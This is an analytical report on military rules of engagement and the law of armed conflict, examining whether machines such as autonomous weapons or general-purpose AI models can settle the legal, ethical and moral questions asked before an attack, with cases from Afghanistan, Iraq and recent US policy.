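# Legal, Ethical and Moral Questions in the Rules of Engagement, and Whether a Machine Can Answer Them

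## The three questions asked before an engagement

Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders that tell a military force when, where, how and against whom it may use force. Soldiers have to decide, often quickly, whether these rules allow them to attack a particular person or object. Armed forces now use machines for parts of that decision, and officers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about how much of it a machine could take over. Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer who had commanded a drone unit, wrote in *The Ethical Use of AI in the Security, Defense Industry* (2021) that a force seeks to satisfy three questions before it engages (attacks) a target. The legal question is "Legally can we engage a target?", the ethical question is "Ethically should we engage the target?", and the moral question is "morally how should we engage it?"

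Phelps also said that AI built for a single task might settle the legal question "a portion of the time", but that with a machine "we will never be able to satisfy the ethical and moral questions". On this account, machines lack context, so a machine may not see, as a person can, that the figure with a gun is a child with a toy.

Phelps knew the decision as a commander. He left the Marine Corps in 2018 as a lieutenant colonel, after five deployments to Iraq and Afghanistan. His last post was commanding Marine Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Squadron Three in Hawaii, according to *Wayne Phelps*, VeteranCrowd Network's profile of him for a veterans' podcast. His book *On Killing Remotely*, about the psychology of people who kill with drones, came out in June 2021.

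Phelps also had a commercial interest in the subject. A periodical database labels his text "Commentary", which suggests that it first ran in a magazine, but Fortem Technologies, a company that makes counter-drone systems, also carries it, dated 21 December 2021. Seven months earlier, Fortem Technologies (2021) had announced that Phelps was joining as Director of Federal Business Development, a job that included supporting its efforts to influence legislation on drones and security. The commentary's two "prime examples" of AI used well in weapons are radars that learn to ignore birds and autonomous drones that catch other drones in a net. Fortem sells both kinds of product. *Installation Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS)*, a Defense Innovation Unit page in the Pentagon's catalogue of commercial technology, lists the company's DroneHunter as an autonomous system with radar, AI analytics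 and a capture net. This is a reason for some care with the commentary's recommendation of defensive systems, because the line Phelps draws permits Fortem's products, but it doesn't count against the three questions.

### The law behind the legal question

The legal question is whether the law and the rules of engagement in force permit an attack on the target. The relevant law is the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to a war fight. Other law, chiefly the United Nations Charter, governs whether they may go to war at all. Three rules of the law of armed conflict matter most for targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes them in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) as binding on every party in every armed conflict.

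Under the rule of distinction, a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. The ICRC (2020) traces the rule to Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A person's status can change within minutes. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities, and a fighter who is wounded or clearly means to surrender may no longer be attacked. An object such as a bridge counts as military only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must be reasonably certain on these points and must assess each target individually.

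Proportionality applies once the target has passed that test. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, and they have no common unit.

The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians.

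Only part of the legal question looks like a recognition task. Software that sorts images may well tell a tank from a bus, which helps with distinction. Deciding whether eight expected civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on one command post is a different kind of task, but it is just as much a part of the legal question. So Phelps's "portion of the time" is probably best read as a portion of the question as well.

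The ICRC allows machines a smaller role than Phelps does. In its view, the assessments under all three rules "cannot be outsourced to machines". Commanders may use software to estimate collateral damage or calculate a blast radius, but they should treat the output as information and not as a legal assessment. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, because Phelps asked whether a machine could get the legal answer right, while the ICRC is concerned with who has the duty to reach it. The ICRC holds that the law places its obligations on human beings, so even if a program identified tanks without error, an officer would still have to determine that the attack was lawful.

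### Autonomous weapons and the machines inside them

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that regulates autonomous weapons in the US armed forces, essentially defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which act by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

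The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. A drone that an operator sends against a column just seen on a certain road is semi-autonomous. The same drone sent to find and destroy any tank of a particular model is autonomous, even if its hardware is unchanged.

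For this reason, the label often depends as much on policy as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its operators make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Phelps cited the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone suspected of autonomously attacking people in Libya in March 2020, as the first offensive autonomous weapon, but its manufacturer, STM, rejects that description. Just Security concluded in July 2026 that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and reported that a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

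Autonomy does not require much intelligence. The Israeli Harpy drone, which seeks out and destroys enemy radars, dates from the early 1990s. Phelps counts even the landmine as a simple autonomous weapon, though the US directive does not cover mines. A landmine answers none of the three questions. It goes off when someone steps on it, and any judgement came from the people who laid it.

It helps to distinguish the kind of weapon from the kind of AI inside it. Narrow AI is built for one task, such as recognising vehicles in images. Phelps contrasted it with artificial general intelligence, a machine with something like the human ability to handle complex tasks through many senses, which he thought was a long way off and perhaps impossible. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, handles many tasks that nobody separately built it for, and fits neither description well. These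 models came into wide use only after Phelps wrote, and they are now part of the argument. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. While a vehicle recogniser returns a label and a probability, a general-purpose model can take in written orders together with a picture and produce reasons for or against an attack. The objection that the machine merely matches shapes therefore applies less to a general-purpose model, though its reasons may still be bad.

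### "Ethical" and "moral"

Phelps does not define "ethically" or "morally". Many soldiers use "ethical" for the code of their profession and "moral" for their personal conscience, so an officer can say without contradiction that an order was ethical but that he could not morally carry it out. Many philosophers treat the words as synonyms. In the passage on the three questions, Phelps uses "ethically" for *whether* to engage and "morally" for *how*, which matches neither usage. He does not keep to this distinction later in the same commentary, where he asks whether there is a "moral imperative" to use AI if it would make fewer mistakes than people do, which is a question about whether to use it.

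The distinction between whether and how is still useful, so from here on this report uses "ethical" and "moral" in fixed senses to mark it. The ethical question is whether a force should engage a target, given that it is permitted to. The moral question is how it should do so, if at all. The argument doesn't depend on these labels, so a reader who prefers the soldiers' or the philosophers' usage can read "whether" for "ethical" and "how" for "moral" throughout.

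Suppose a patrol has a lone enemy sentry in its sights. The legal question is whether the patrol may shoot him, and it may, because he is a combatant, he has not surrendered, and the rules of engagement permit the shot. The ethical question is whether it should. The depot behind him is empty and a ceasefire begins in an hour, so killing him would achieve nothing, and the patrol leader may well decide against it. If the leader does decide to act, the moral question covers which weapon to use, when to attack, and whether to call on the sentry to surrender. These questions can overlap. If a family were in a farmhouse nearby, the choice of weapon would also fall under the legal duty of precautions. And if the patrol can find no acceptable way to attack, the answer to the ethical question becomes no.

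### Two claims in one sentence

Phelps makes two claims about machines, and they need different kinds of support. The first is the empirical claim that the narrow systems of the day lack the context that the ethical and moral questions require. The second is that no machine could ever answer these questions, even in principle.

Nearly everything in the commentary supports the empirical claim. Smoke, rain and fog can make a system less accurate even at recognizing tanks and artillery. Someone fooled computer vision by sticking a note on an object with the name of a different object written on it. Identifying an individual person or judging what that person intends is harder still. Phelps concluded that current technology was not "mature enough" to do these things in an offensive weapon. These claims can all be tested, and a later system could do better, as the word "mature" suggests one will.

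The claim of principle does not follow from it. Set out in steps, the reasoning would run like this:

1. To answer the ethical and moral questions, one has to grasp the context.
2. Present narrow AI does not grasp the context.
3. Therefore present narrow AI cannot answer them.
4. Therefore no machine will ever answer them.

The first three steps hold if the premises are true. To get from the third to the fourth, Phelps needs a further premise, either that no machine could ever grasp context or that the answers require something besides context which machines cannot have. He does not argue for the former. His conclusion seems to cover all machines, because the sentence containing "never" refers at its end to "a machine" without qualification, and the close of the commentary also points to that reading. But the sentence opens with "With narrow AI in weapon systems", and if those words govern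 all of it, he makes no claim about more capable machines.

In the commentary, Phelps considers the objection that a machine never gets tired or frightened and might do less collateral damage than a person. He accepts this as a valid argument for letting machines decide but still rejects the conclusion, because he holds that war must have a human cost and that it "must always be difficult to kill another human being". This is an argument of principle that does not depend on context, so it would apply equally to a machine that recognised every child and every toy gun. It would also need a defence, which the commentary does not supply, because someone whose family dies through a tired gunner's mistake may not see why the gunner's difficulty was worth preserving.

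The same two claims still appear together in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) by Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Ramos argues in principle that in close combat on the ground AI "structurally cannot replace what a human can do", and that the obstacle is judgement, not data or computing power. Yet Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter to confuse a sensor, and much of the case rests on how badly "modern AI" copes with disorder. If machines cannot judge at all, they cannot judge over the ocean either, although less judgement is needed there. How much disorder a system can handle is a matter of degree that tests can measure.

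There are four views on these claims. The first is that machines lack the context to judge, which is Phelps's empirical claim and is open to revision as machines change. The second is that no machine could be entitled to answer, however accurate, because a decision to kill has to come from someone who can understand it and be held responsible for it. The third is more hopeful about the engineering, and holds that people can write the answers into the machine beforehand as limits on what it may do. The fourth is that the commander answers before launch by choosing the target, place and time, so the weapon has no ethical or moral question left to decide. The US directive leans toward this fourth view, since it requires weapons to complete their engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators, and otherwise to break off or ask for further instructions.

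## How rules of engagement contain the three questions

Before a commander chooses a target, a place and a time, orders from other people, some of them far more senior and thousands of miles away, have already limited what the force may attack, with which weapons and on whose approval. If Phelps is right that a force satisfies a legal, an ethical and a moral question before it engages, those orders should address all three. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, ROE reflect "legal, policy, and operational considerations". The Operational Law Handbook's *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter for US Army lawyers, groups the purposes of ROE under the same three headings. Neither list mentions ethics or morals, but much of what Phelps would call ethical is covered by policy, and some of what he would call moral is already law.

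### From the standing rules to the soldier's card

US forces abroad start from the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that dates from 1994 and took its present form in June 2005. Much of it is secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) released a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The standing rules separate self-defence from force used to accomplish a mission. A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit, but may limit how individual members defend themselves. To adjust the rules for a mission, commanders use "supplemental measures", a numbered list of permissions and restrictions. Measures 001 to 099 concern actions that need the Secretary of Defense's approval, and measures 100 to 599 let commanders limit force.

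Commanders at each level can add to the rules. The Secretary's decisions go to a combatant commander, the four-star officer responsible for a theatre such as the Middle East, who adds measures for that theatre. The head of a task force adds more for the mission. For example, if the theatre rules don't restrict unobserved indirect fire (artillery fire at a target that nobody on the firing side can see), a task force commander who thinks it too dangerous can add a restriction. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer quoted in Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*, counted as many as nine levels at which officers may add to the standing rules. Officers at each level may tighten the rules they receive, and must notify the Secretary if they do, but may not loosen them.

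At the lowest level, the rules are printed on a card that fits in a uniform pocket. The Operational Law Handbook recommends short sentences with one idea in each. It also warns that a soldier in a crisis will have no time to consult the card, so soldiers have to learn the rules mainly through training. For example, a squad might man a mock roadblock while role players approach peacefully, grow agitated and perhaps start shooting. Soldiers therefore go into combat relying partly on the written rules and partly on a trained sense of what a threat looks like, which nobody has written down.

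Other countries build their rules differently. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers model rules, with blanks marked "SPECIFY", that any nation can use, and the later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* has the same purpose. A US commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no one has restricted, whereas under the Sanremo approach a commander has no authority, beyond self-defence, for anything the rules leave out. A person who transfers between forces can learn this difference quickly, but someone who reads only the text, or programs from it, could easily miss it.

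### Status, conduct and certainty

A soldier may lawfully fire on someone because of who the person is or what the person is doing. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US troops may attack its members because of their status, without waiting for a threatening act, unless those members are surrendering or are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through wounds or sickness).

Otherwise the soldier has to look at conduct. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force against them. Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to obstruct the forces' mission. "Imminent" is difficult to apply because, under the standing rules, it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and the decision depends on all the facts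 and circumstances known at the time. Troops may therefore act before the first shot, but the rules don't specify how long before.

Cole and colleagues suggest some signs of hostile intent: a person aims a weapon, an aircraft takes up an attack profile, a ship directs its targeting radar at another ship or ignores a warning. They look for both capability and intention, and deny that any checklist can be conclusive. The American rules for sea and air include the same warning: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Censors removed most of the indicators for aircraft from these rules but left in several reasons to hold fire: the pilot may be a defector who needs safe passage, the aircraft may be in distress, or its crew may be lost. These possibilities are very close to the context that Phelps thinks a machine lacks, and they are part of the legal question. If a machine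 cannot weigh them, it will get some of the legal answers wrong too.

Soldiers can sometimes create better evidence. At a checkpoint they use signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots to slow an approaching car, partly for protection and partly because the driver's reaction may reveal something about intent. A driver who accelerates past three warnings looks more dangerous than one who stops, although a frightened driver with bad brakes may look just as dangerous.

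Troops commonly need positive identification before attacking a declared enemy. The card for US ground forces in Iraq in 2003 defined it, without giving a percentage, as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target", and soldiers who lacked it were to ask the next higher commander. One group of Sanremo rules lets a commander turn part of this test into a procedure by ordering that identification rest on a specified number or combination of means, such as sight, thermal imaging, intercepted signals and flight path. Software can check whether three sensors agree, but their agreement may not amount to reasonable certainty, because one good decoy could fool all three.

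The law provides a default for doubtful cases. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that the Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023. Those planning an attack must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available indicates a military objective. The rule does not specify how much information is enough to overcome this presumption.

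For some targets and operations, the person who can see the situation has no authority to decide. Only the President or the Secretary may authorise US troops to defend designated foreign forces or foreign civilians. In the Sanremo scheme, a senior commander may "retain" a rule, which then has no effect until that commander releases it. Planners also keep lists of objects that nobody may strike and of others that need special permission. A machine could easily follow this part of ROE, as long as somebody kept the lists correct.

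### Policy limits stricter than the law

ROE may be stricter than the law, but they may never permit what it forbids. The Sanremo handbook's examples include a ban on attacks with any foreseeable collateral damage, a ban on attacks that planners expect to kill children or more than a specified number of people, and an order to disable an objective that the law would allow the force to destroy.

Each of these settles an ethical question for a whole class of cases. The law might allow an attack that would probably kill a child, if the target were important enough. A commander who rules out every such attack has decided that the force should not carry one out even when the law permits it. The gunner who later obeys does not need to reconsider the question, and may not know that anyone considered it.

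The official reasons for such limits are seldom ethical ones. The Operational Law Handbook cites world opinion, the host country's law and the risk of escalation. These reasons are prudential, but setting the limits still involves Phelps's ethical question, because it means deciding how much danger to civilians, to soldiers and to the mission a force should accept. The motive does affect how long a limit lasts, since a rule adopted to please allies loses its purpose once they stop caring about it.

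Officials do sometimes use moral language. Military doctrine quoted by Just Security defines the legitimacy of an operation partly by its actual and perceived "legality, morality, and rightness". When the revised Law of War Manual came out, the Pentagon's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, called the protection of civilians "both a moral necessity and a strategic imperative", according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

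The best-known limit of this kind is a tactical directive that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued in July 2009 and published in part. He allowed air strikes and indirect fire on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which he kept secret, or in self-defence when troops had no other option. The law would have permitted some of the strikes he ruled out, because a house from which fighters are shooting is normally a military objective. McChrystal acknowledged that restraint put his own troops at risk but argued that an alienated population would put them at greater risk. He wrote that civilian casualties were "also a legal and a moral issue", but he treated them above all as an operational one.

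The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Air attacks accounted for 359 of the deaths in 2009 and 171 in 2010. Less fighting cannot explain the decline, since US troop numbers roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010. However, the figures alone do not isolate the directive's effect, and McChrystal's predecessors had also issued guidance on civilian casualties. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on a military news site, cites later US military analysis that credited the directive, along with commanders' pressure to follow it, with contributing to the decline.

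Troops complained that they could not get air support when they needed it. Part of the trouble seems to have been that officers at successive levels of command each added a margin of caution before passing the rule down, so a platoon could end up with a stricter rule than the one McChrystal wrote. When General David Petraeus took over and reissued the directive in August 2010, he forbade subordinate commanders to tighten it further without his approval.

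McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation and that he expected his force to absorb his intent. A platoon leader facing a compound with a family inside and a machine gun on the roof had the general's priorities and a set of conditions, but still had to judge whether withdrawing was a real option.

### A number for expected deaths

Collateral damage estimation is the procedure by which planners forecast the harm a strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. In the American version, which the Joint Chiefs set out in a 2012 instruction, the planner works through five questions:

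1. Can the planner positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many people will the strike probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive, and do the ROE require a more senior officer to decide?

Planners get the fourth answer by multiplying, roughly, the affected area, the number of people they expect per unit of area, and the share of those people likely to become casualties. In an invented example, a bomb would affect 300 square metres of an apartment block. Planners assume four people per 100 square metres at night and expect half of those affected to be killed or hurt, so the estimate is 300 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 6. If the local commander's cut-off is five, the request goes to a higher headquarters. At midday, with one person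 per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to 1.5 and the local commander may decide.

The cut-off can be high. The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that, during that year's invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The threshold of 30 therefore triggered a senior review but did not prohibit strikes above it. The Sanremo version does prohibit attacks above a specified number. The two rules look alike on paper, but a programmer who mistook one for the other would build a very different weapon.

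Neither version replaces the proportionality rule. An attack expected to kill four civilians is unlawful if four is excessive for the advantage expected, and one expected to kill forty may be lawful if the target is important enough. The threshold of 30 does not come from the law of armed conflict. Someone had to decide how many foreign civilians an officer could put at risk before referring the decision to a minister. Such choices change with public feeling as well as with technology. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, attribute the central place of precision attacks partly to changing international expectations about avoiding collateral damage.

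The estimate is also less exact than it looks, because it rests on assumptions about how many people are usually in a kind of building at a certain hour and does not account for passers-by nobody knew about. Cole and colleagues note that such policy limits generally do not apply in self-defence. A pilot called to help troops under fire may have to decide without the number that a planner with two days may have.

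### How much of "how" is already law

Phelps's moral question is how to engage, and the law settles much of it where civilians are concerned. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon and method. The officer must choose a smaller bomb or a later hour if it would achieve the same result with less danger to nearby civilians and nothing prevents its use. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, the treaty that states this duty, but it regards the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, according to Just Security. The duty depends heavily on what is feasible, and an officer with one aircraft and one type of bomb has few options.

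The model checklist in the Sanremo handbook shows how closely the questions are mixed. The first steps check authority under the ROE and no-strike lists, and the next assess the target's military value and the expected civilian harm. If harm is expected, the planner must establish that the ROE allow it, look for another target that offers the same advantage at less risk, take precautions in the choice of weapon and method, give a warning where circumstances permit, and judge whether the remaining harm is excessive. The steps alternate between policy and law, and between whether to attack and how. The eleventh and last step reads "ATTACK PERMITTED", with a duty to reassess if circumstances change. The checklist never requires the commander to attack, so even someone who completes it perfectly still has an ethical decision to make.

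Lawyers disagree about how far the law limits the way soldiers may use force against enemy fighters. In guidance published in 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross held that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is necessary for a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. In one of its examples, an unarmed civilian in a restaurant is passing targeting information to an air force by telephone. The civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities and so has lost protection from attack. But if the soldiers' own side firmly controls the area, they may be able to arrest the caller without additional risk, and the Red Cross's view is that they should then not kill the caller.

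Hays Parks, a former Pentagon law-of-war specialist who had taken part in the expert meetings behind the guidance, rejected this in 2010. He thought the Red Cross had brought a policing standard into war with no basis in treaties or in the practice of states. Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended the Red Cross in 2013 with a more limited claim, that in narrow circumstances and with many qualifications, the law supports capturing an enemy rather than wounding him, and wounding rather than killing him, where the lesser harm would also put him out of action. Michael Schmitt replied the same year that existing law contains no such general duty. He would deal with the most troubling cases by asking whether the fighter is already in the other side's power, and therefore *hors de combat*.

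Goodman and Schmitt disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both would forbid killing someone who is effectively a prisoner. They disagree about the fighter who could be captured at little risk but has not yet been captured or tried to surrender. The US rules match the view of Schmitt and Parks here, since troops may engage a member of a declared hostile force until that person surrenders or is out of combat. Under those rules, the patrol leader may choose, out of policy or conscience, to call on the lone sentry to surrender. If Goodman is right, the law sometimes requires it. The boundary between the moral and legal questions is therefore not fixed, and using a weapon that cannot accept a surrender would in some cases be unlawful on Goodman's account but lawful on Schmitt's.

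### Changes in the policy layer

Law of this kind changes slowly, but a commander can change a rule of engagement with a message. The Operational Law Handbook recommends printing new rules on card of a different colour and destroying the old cards, so that nobody fights under outdated rules. ROE written as code would need an equally reliable way to withdraw old versions.

Recent American policy shows how much this layer can change. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense (now styled Secretary of War), signed a directive early in his tenure that eased limits on air strikes. On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran and two days after a strike on an Iranian girls' school, he told reporters that there would be "no stupid rules of engagement" and that American forces would fight to win without wasting time or lives.

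Hegseth's defenders have a serious case. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Washington Examiner in *'No stupid rules of engagement' for US when it comes to war* (2026) that it was good "to constrain the warfighter as little as possible". According to the same article, General Alex Grynkewich gave two reasons for the faster pace of US strikes in March 2025 on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The force had a broader set of targets, and the President had delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander, who could react to opportunities as they arose. A target may escape while a request passes through several headquarters, and the people waiting for an answer may be under fire. Hegseth can also be read as attacking only badly drafted or overcautious rules.

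Tempo is a poor measure of whether the judgements were good, though. The monitoring group Airwars found that the 2025 campaign in Yemen killed almost as many civilians in 52 days as US action there had killed in the previous 23 years. Delegation also changes who answers the ethical question. The more junior officer has a more current view of the target but less time, and probably fewer lawyers to consult.

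Hegseth also reduced the staff who help officers answer the three questions. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that he had removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general classed all eleven objectives of the department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm as at risk because work on them had stopped. The department had earlier mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. The inspector general also found that the department lacked some of the people and capabilities it needed to comply fully with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have.

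Cuts of this kind can change the answers even when the rules stay the same. A threshold of five expected deaths protects fewer people if nobody has checked who now lives in the building. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands told the inspector general that the cuts raised the risk to missions and to their own personnel. The dangers described in the report included misidentified targets.

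Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command was fighting the war with Iran, spoke differently from Hegseth. Breaking Defense reported in June, in *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026), that he had sent his forces a memo dated 26 May. Cooper told them to distinguish fighters from civilians in every strike and to "exercise judgment before you employ your weapons". He wrote that the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality". His spokesman called the memo a general reminder, so it is weak evidence of a quarrel with Hegseth. Both the memo and Hegseth's slogan are also weak evidence of what the ROE for Iran permitted, because the rules are secret.

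On 13 March Hegseth promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". Giving no quarter means refusing to take prisoners, which the law of armed conflict prohibits. A Secretary may raise or abolish a casualty threshold, which is a matter of policy, but has no power to authorise forces to give no quarter.

The table sorts the main decisions by how far rules and law fix them in advance. The middle columns show where a machine would have written rules or law to apply, although a standard such as "reasonable" still needs somebody's judgement.

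| Decision | Written as a number, list or named authority | Written as a standard | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a lawful target? | Declared hostile forces; no-strike lists; sometimes the number of sensors that must agree | "Reasonable certainty" | Whether the evidence is good enough here |
| Is an attack imminent? | Nothing conclusive, only indicators | All facts and circumstances known at the time | How to read a driver or pilot, and how long to wait |
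| Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | A threshold for higher approval, such as 30 deaths in Iraq in 2003, or a ceiling | "Excessive" in relation to the military advantage | What the target is worth, and whether to forgo a lawful strike |
| Which weapon, place and time? | Weapons, tactics and areas that are off limits or need approval | "Feasible" precautions | The choice among the options that remain |
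| Capture or kill? | Usually nothing | No attack on those surrendering or *hors de combat*; for the Red Cross, also no more force than is "actually necessary" | Whether to offer a chance to surrender where the law does not require it |
| Attack at all? | Nothing | A US commander's obligation to defend the unit | Whether to use the permission |

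## The case that machines lack the context to judge

Much of what rules of engagement leave to the soldier on the spot is judging the situation, such as whether a driver is attacking or only frightened, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Phelps says this takes "context", which he thinks people would still handle better than machines even if engineers had solved every problem in recognising objects and people. He doesn't define the word, but it is reasonable to take it to mean everything relevant to the decision that can't be seen in the target itself, such as who lives in the house, what happened on the road yesterday, or what people there normally do at that hour.

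Paul Scharre, a former soldier who later led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a well-known case in *Army of None* (2018). In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported, at its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Petrov had two main reasons for doubt. Ground radar showed no missiles, and a programmer could have automated that check. He also thought that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, a judgment that required him to understand the purpose of such an attack.

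The argument from context can be made stronger than Phelps made it:

1. Whether a force may attack someone, and whether it should, depends on the situation as well as on what the person looks like.
2. Nobody can list all the relevant facts beforehand, because almost anything may turn out to matter, including a wedding, a school holiday or a car's bad brakes.
3. A narrow system responds only to features that its designers or its training data have picked out.
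4. So sooner or later it will meet a case in which some other fact changes the answer, and it will attack anyway.

A system that fails in this way could still make fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do, so the worry is about the kind of mistake it makes. A soldier who notices something odd can wait or ask, while a classifier with no category for the odd thing may return a label and a probability as usual. An enemy who learns which features the system responds to can also create such cases on purpose.

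### A child with a gun

Phelps imagines a vision system that correctly identifies a child as a human with a weapon. He writes that this may be legally enough to authorise a strike if the rules of engagement permit it, but that a person would see a child and "ethically would not authorize an engagement". He also asks how a machine could distinguish a child with a realistic toy from a short adult with a rifle. The example covers at least three situations, and the legal answer is not the same in all of them.

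A child playing with a toy gun is a protected civilian, and no rule of engagement can change that. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, civilians lose protection when they participate directly in hostilities, and an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. And the act must be designed to support one side in the conflict against another. Playing with a toy gun meets none of these conditions.

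An attacker who is unsure whether the child's gun is a toy must presume that the child is a civilian. The ICRC asks for less certainty than a criminal court would, but as much as the circumstances reasonably allow, given the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision could do to the force or to civilians. The operator of a drone circling out of range can usually wait for a better view, but a soldier who sees a barrel swing towards him at ten metres cannot. If he reasonably mistakes the toy for a rifle and fires, he may have acted lawfully in self-defence, even though the child was never a lawful target.

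That excuse doesn't cover a machine that fires on anything it classifies as a "human with a weapon", because its procedure never checks whether the human is a civilian. The machine therefore fails on the law, although Phelps presents the case as one where it satisfies the law and fails only on ethics. Some American lawyers dislike the presumption of civilian status. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) criticises the Pentagon for adopting it and warns that it could endanger both civilians and troops. But even without the presumption, US troops would need reasonable certainty that the target was legitimate, and a gun-shaped object in a child's hand does not provide that.

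Suppose the rifle is real, and the child is carrying it along a path with the barrel pointing down. Carrying a rifle does not by itself make the child a lawful target, since the child may be guarding a herd or taking the rifle home to a parent. On the ICRC's account, even a civilian who shoots at marauding soldiers to stop them looting or killing is not taking part in the hostilities. However, the ICRC counts the journey to a particular attack as part of that attack, so a child on the way to an ambush has lost protection. Members of an armed group whose continuing function is to fight may be attacked even between operations. The ICRC accepts that children below the lawful age of recruitment can lose protection too.

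An image of the path will seldom show whether someone is a herder or a fighter. Whether someone is travelling to an attack depends, in the ICRC's words, on "a multitude of situational factors" that nobody can describe fully in the abstract. If the soldiers do not know, they must presume that the child is protected. If they know that the child is going to an attack, perhaps from an intercepted call, the law may permit them to fire, and the ethical question becomes separate from the legal one only in that case. They might instead warn the patrol that the child is walking towards, block the path, or wait. This version fits Phelps's purpose much better than the toy gun.

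In the last version, the child aims the rifle at a soldier. The rules of engagement permit self-defence, and if the child is acting for an armed group, this is also direct participation in hostilities. The law on children is not entirely settled, and Birhane (2021) describes a dilemma over whether their special protection against recruitment should also limit when a force may target them. Under the prevailing rules the soldier may probably fire, and this is the case where it is hardest to share Phelps's confidence that a person would refuse to. One soldier may shoot because a comrade is about to die, while another may take cover and shout. Both know that they are facing a child, so neither lacks context in any obvious way. The difficulty is in weighing one life against another. The argument from context is therefore strongest when the child is carrying the rifle, because a missing fact decides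 the answer, and weaker when the child is aiming it.

### Soldiers who held their fire

In spring 2004 Scharre was with a sniper team watching infiltration routes near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl of about five or six came up from a village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, often glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and assumed she was whistling to the goats, but later realised she was carrying a radio. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The team fought them off, then called for extraction as a crowd of villagers gathered below.

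Scharre points out that the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants. The girl was reporting the team's position, so he thinks killing her would have been legal but wrong. When the soldiers discussed what they should do differently next time, nobody raised the possibility of shooting her.

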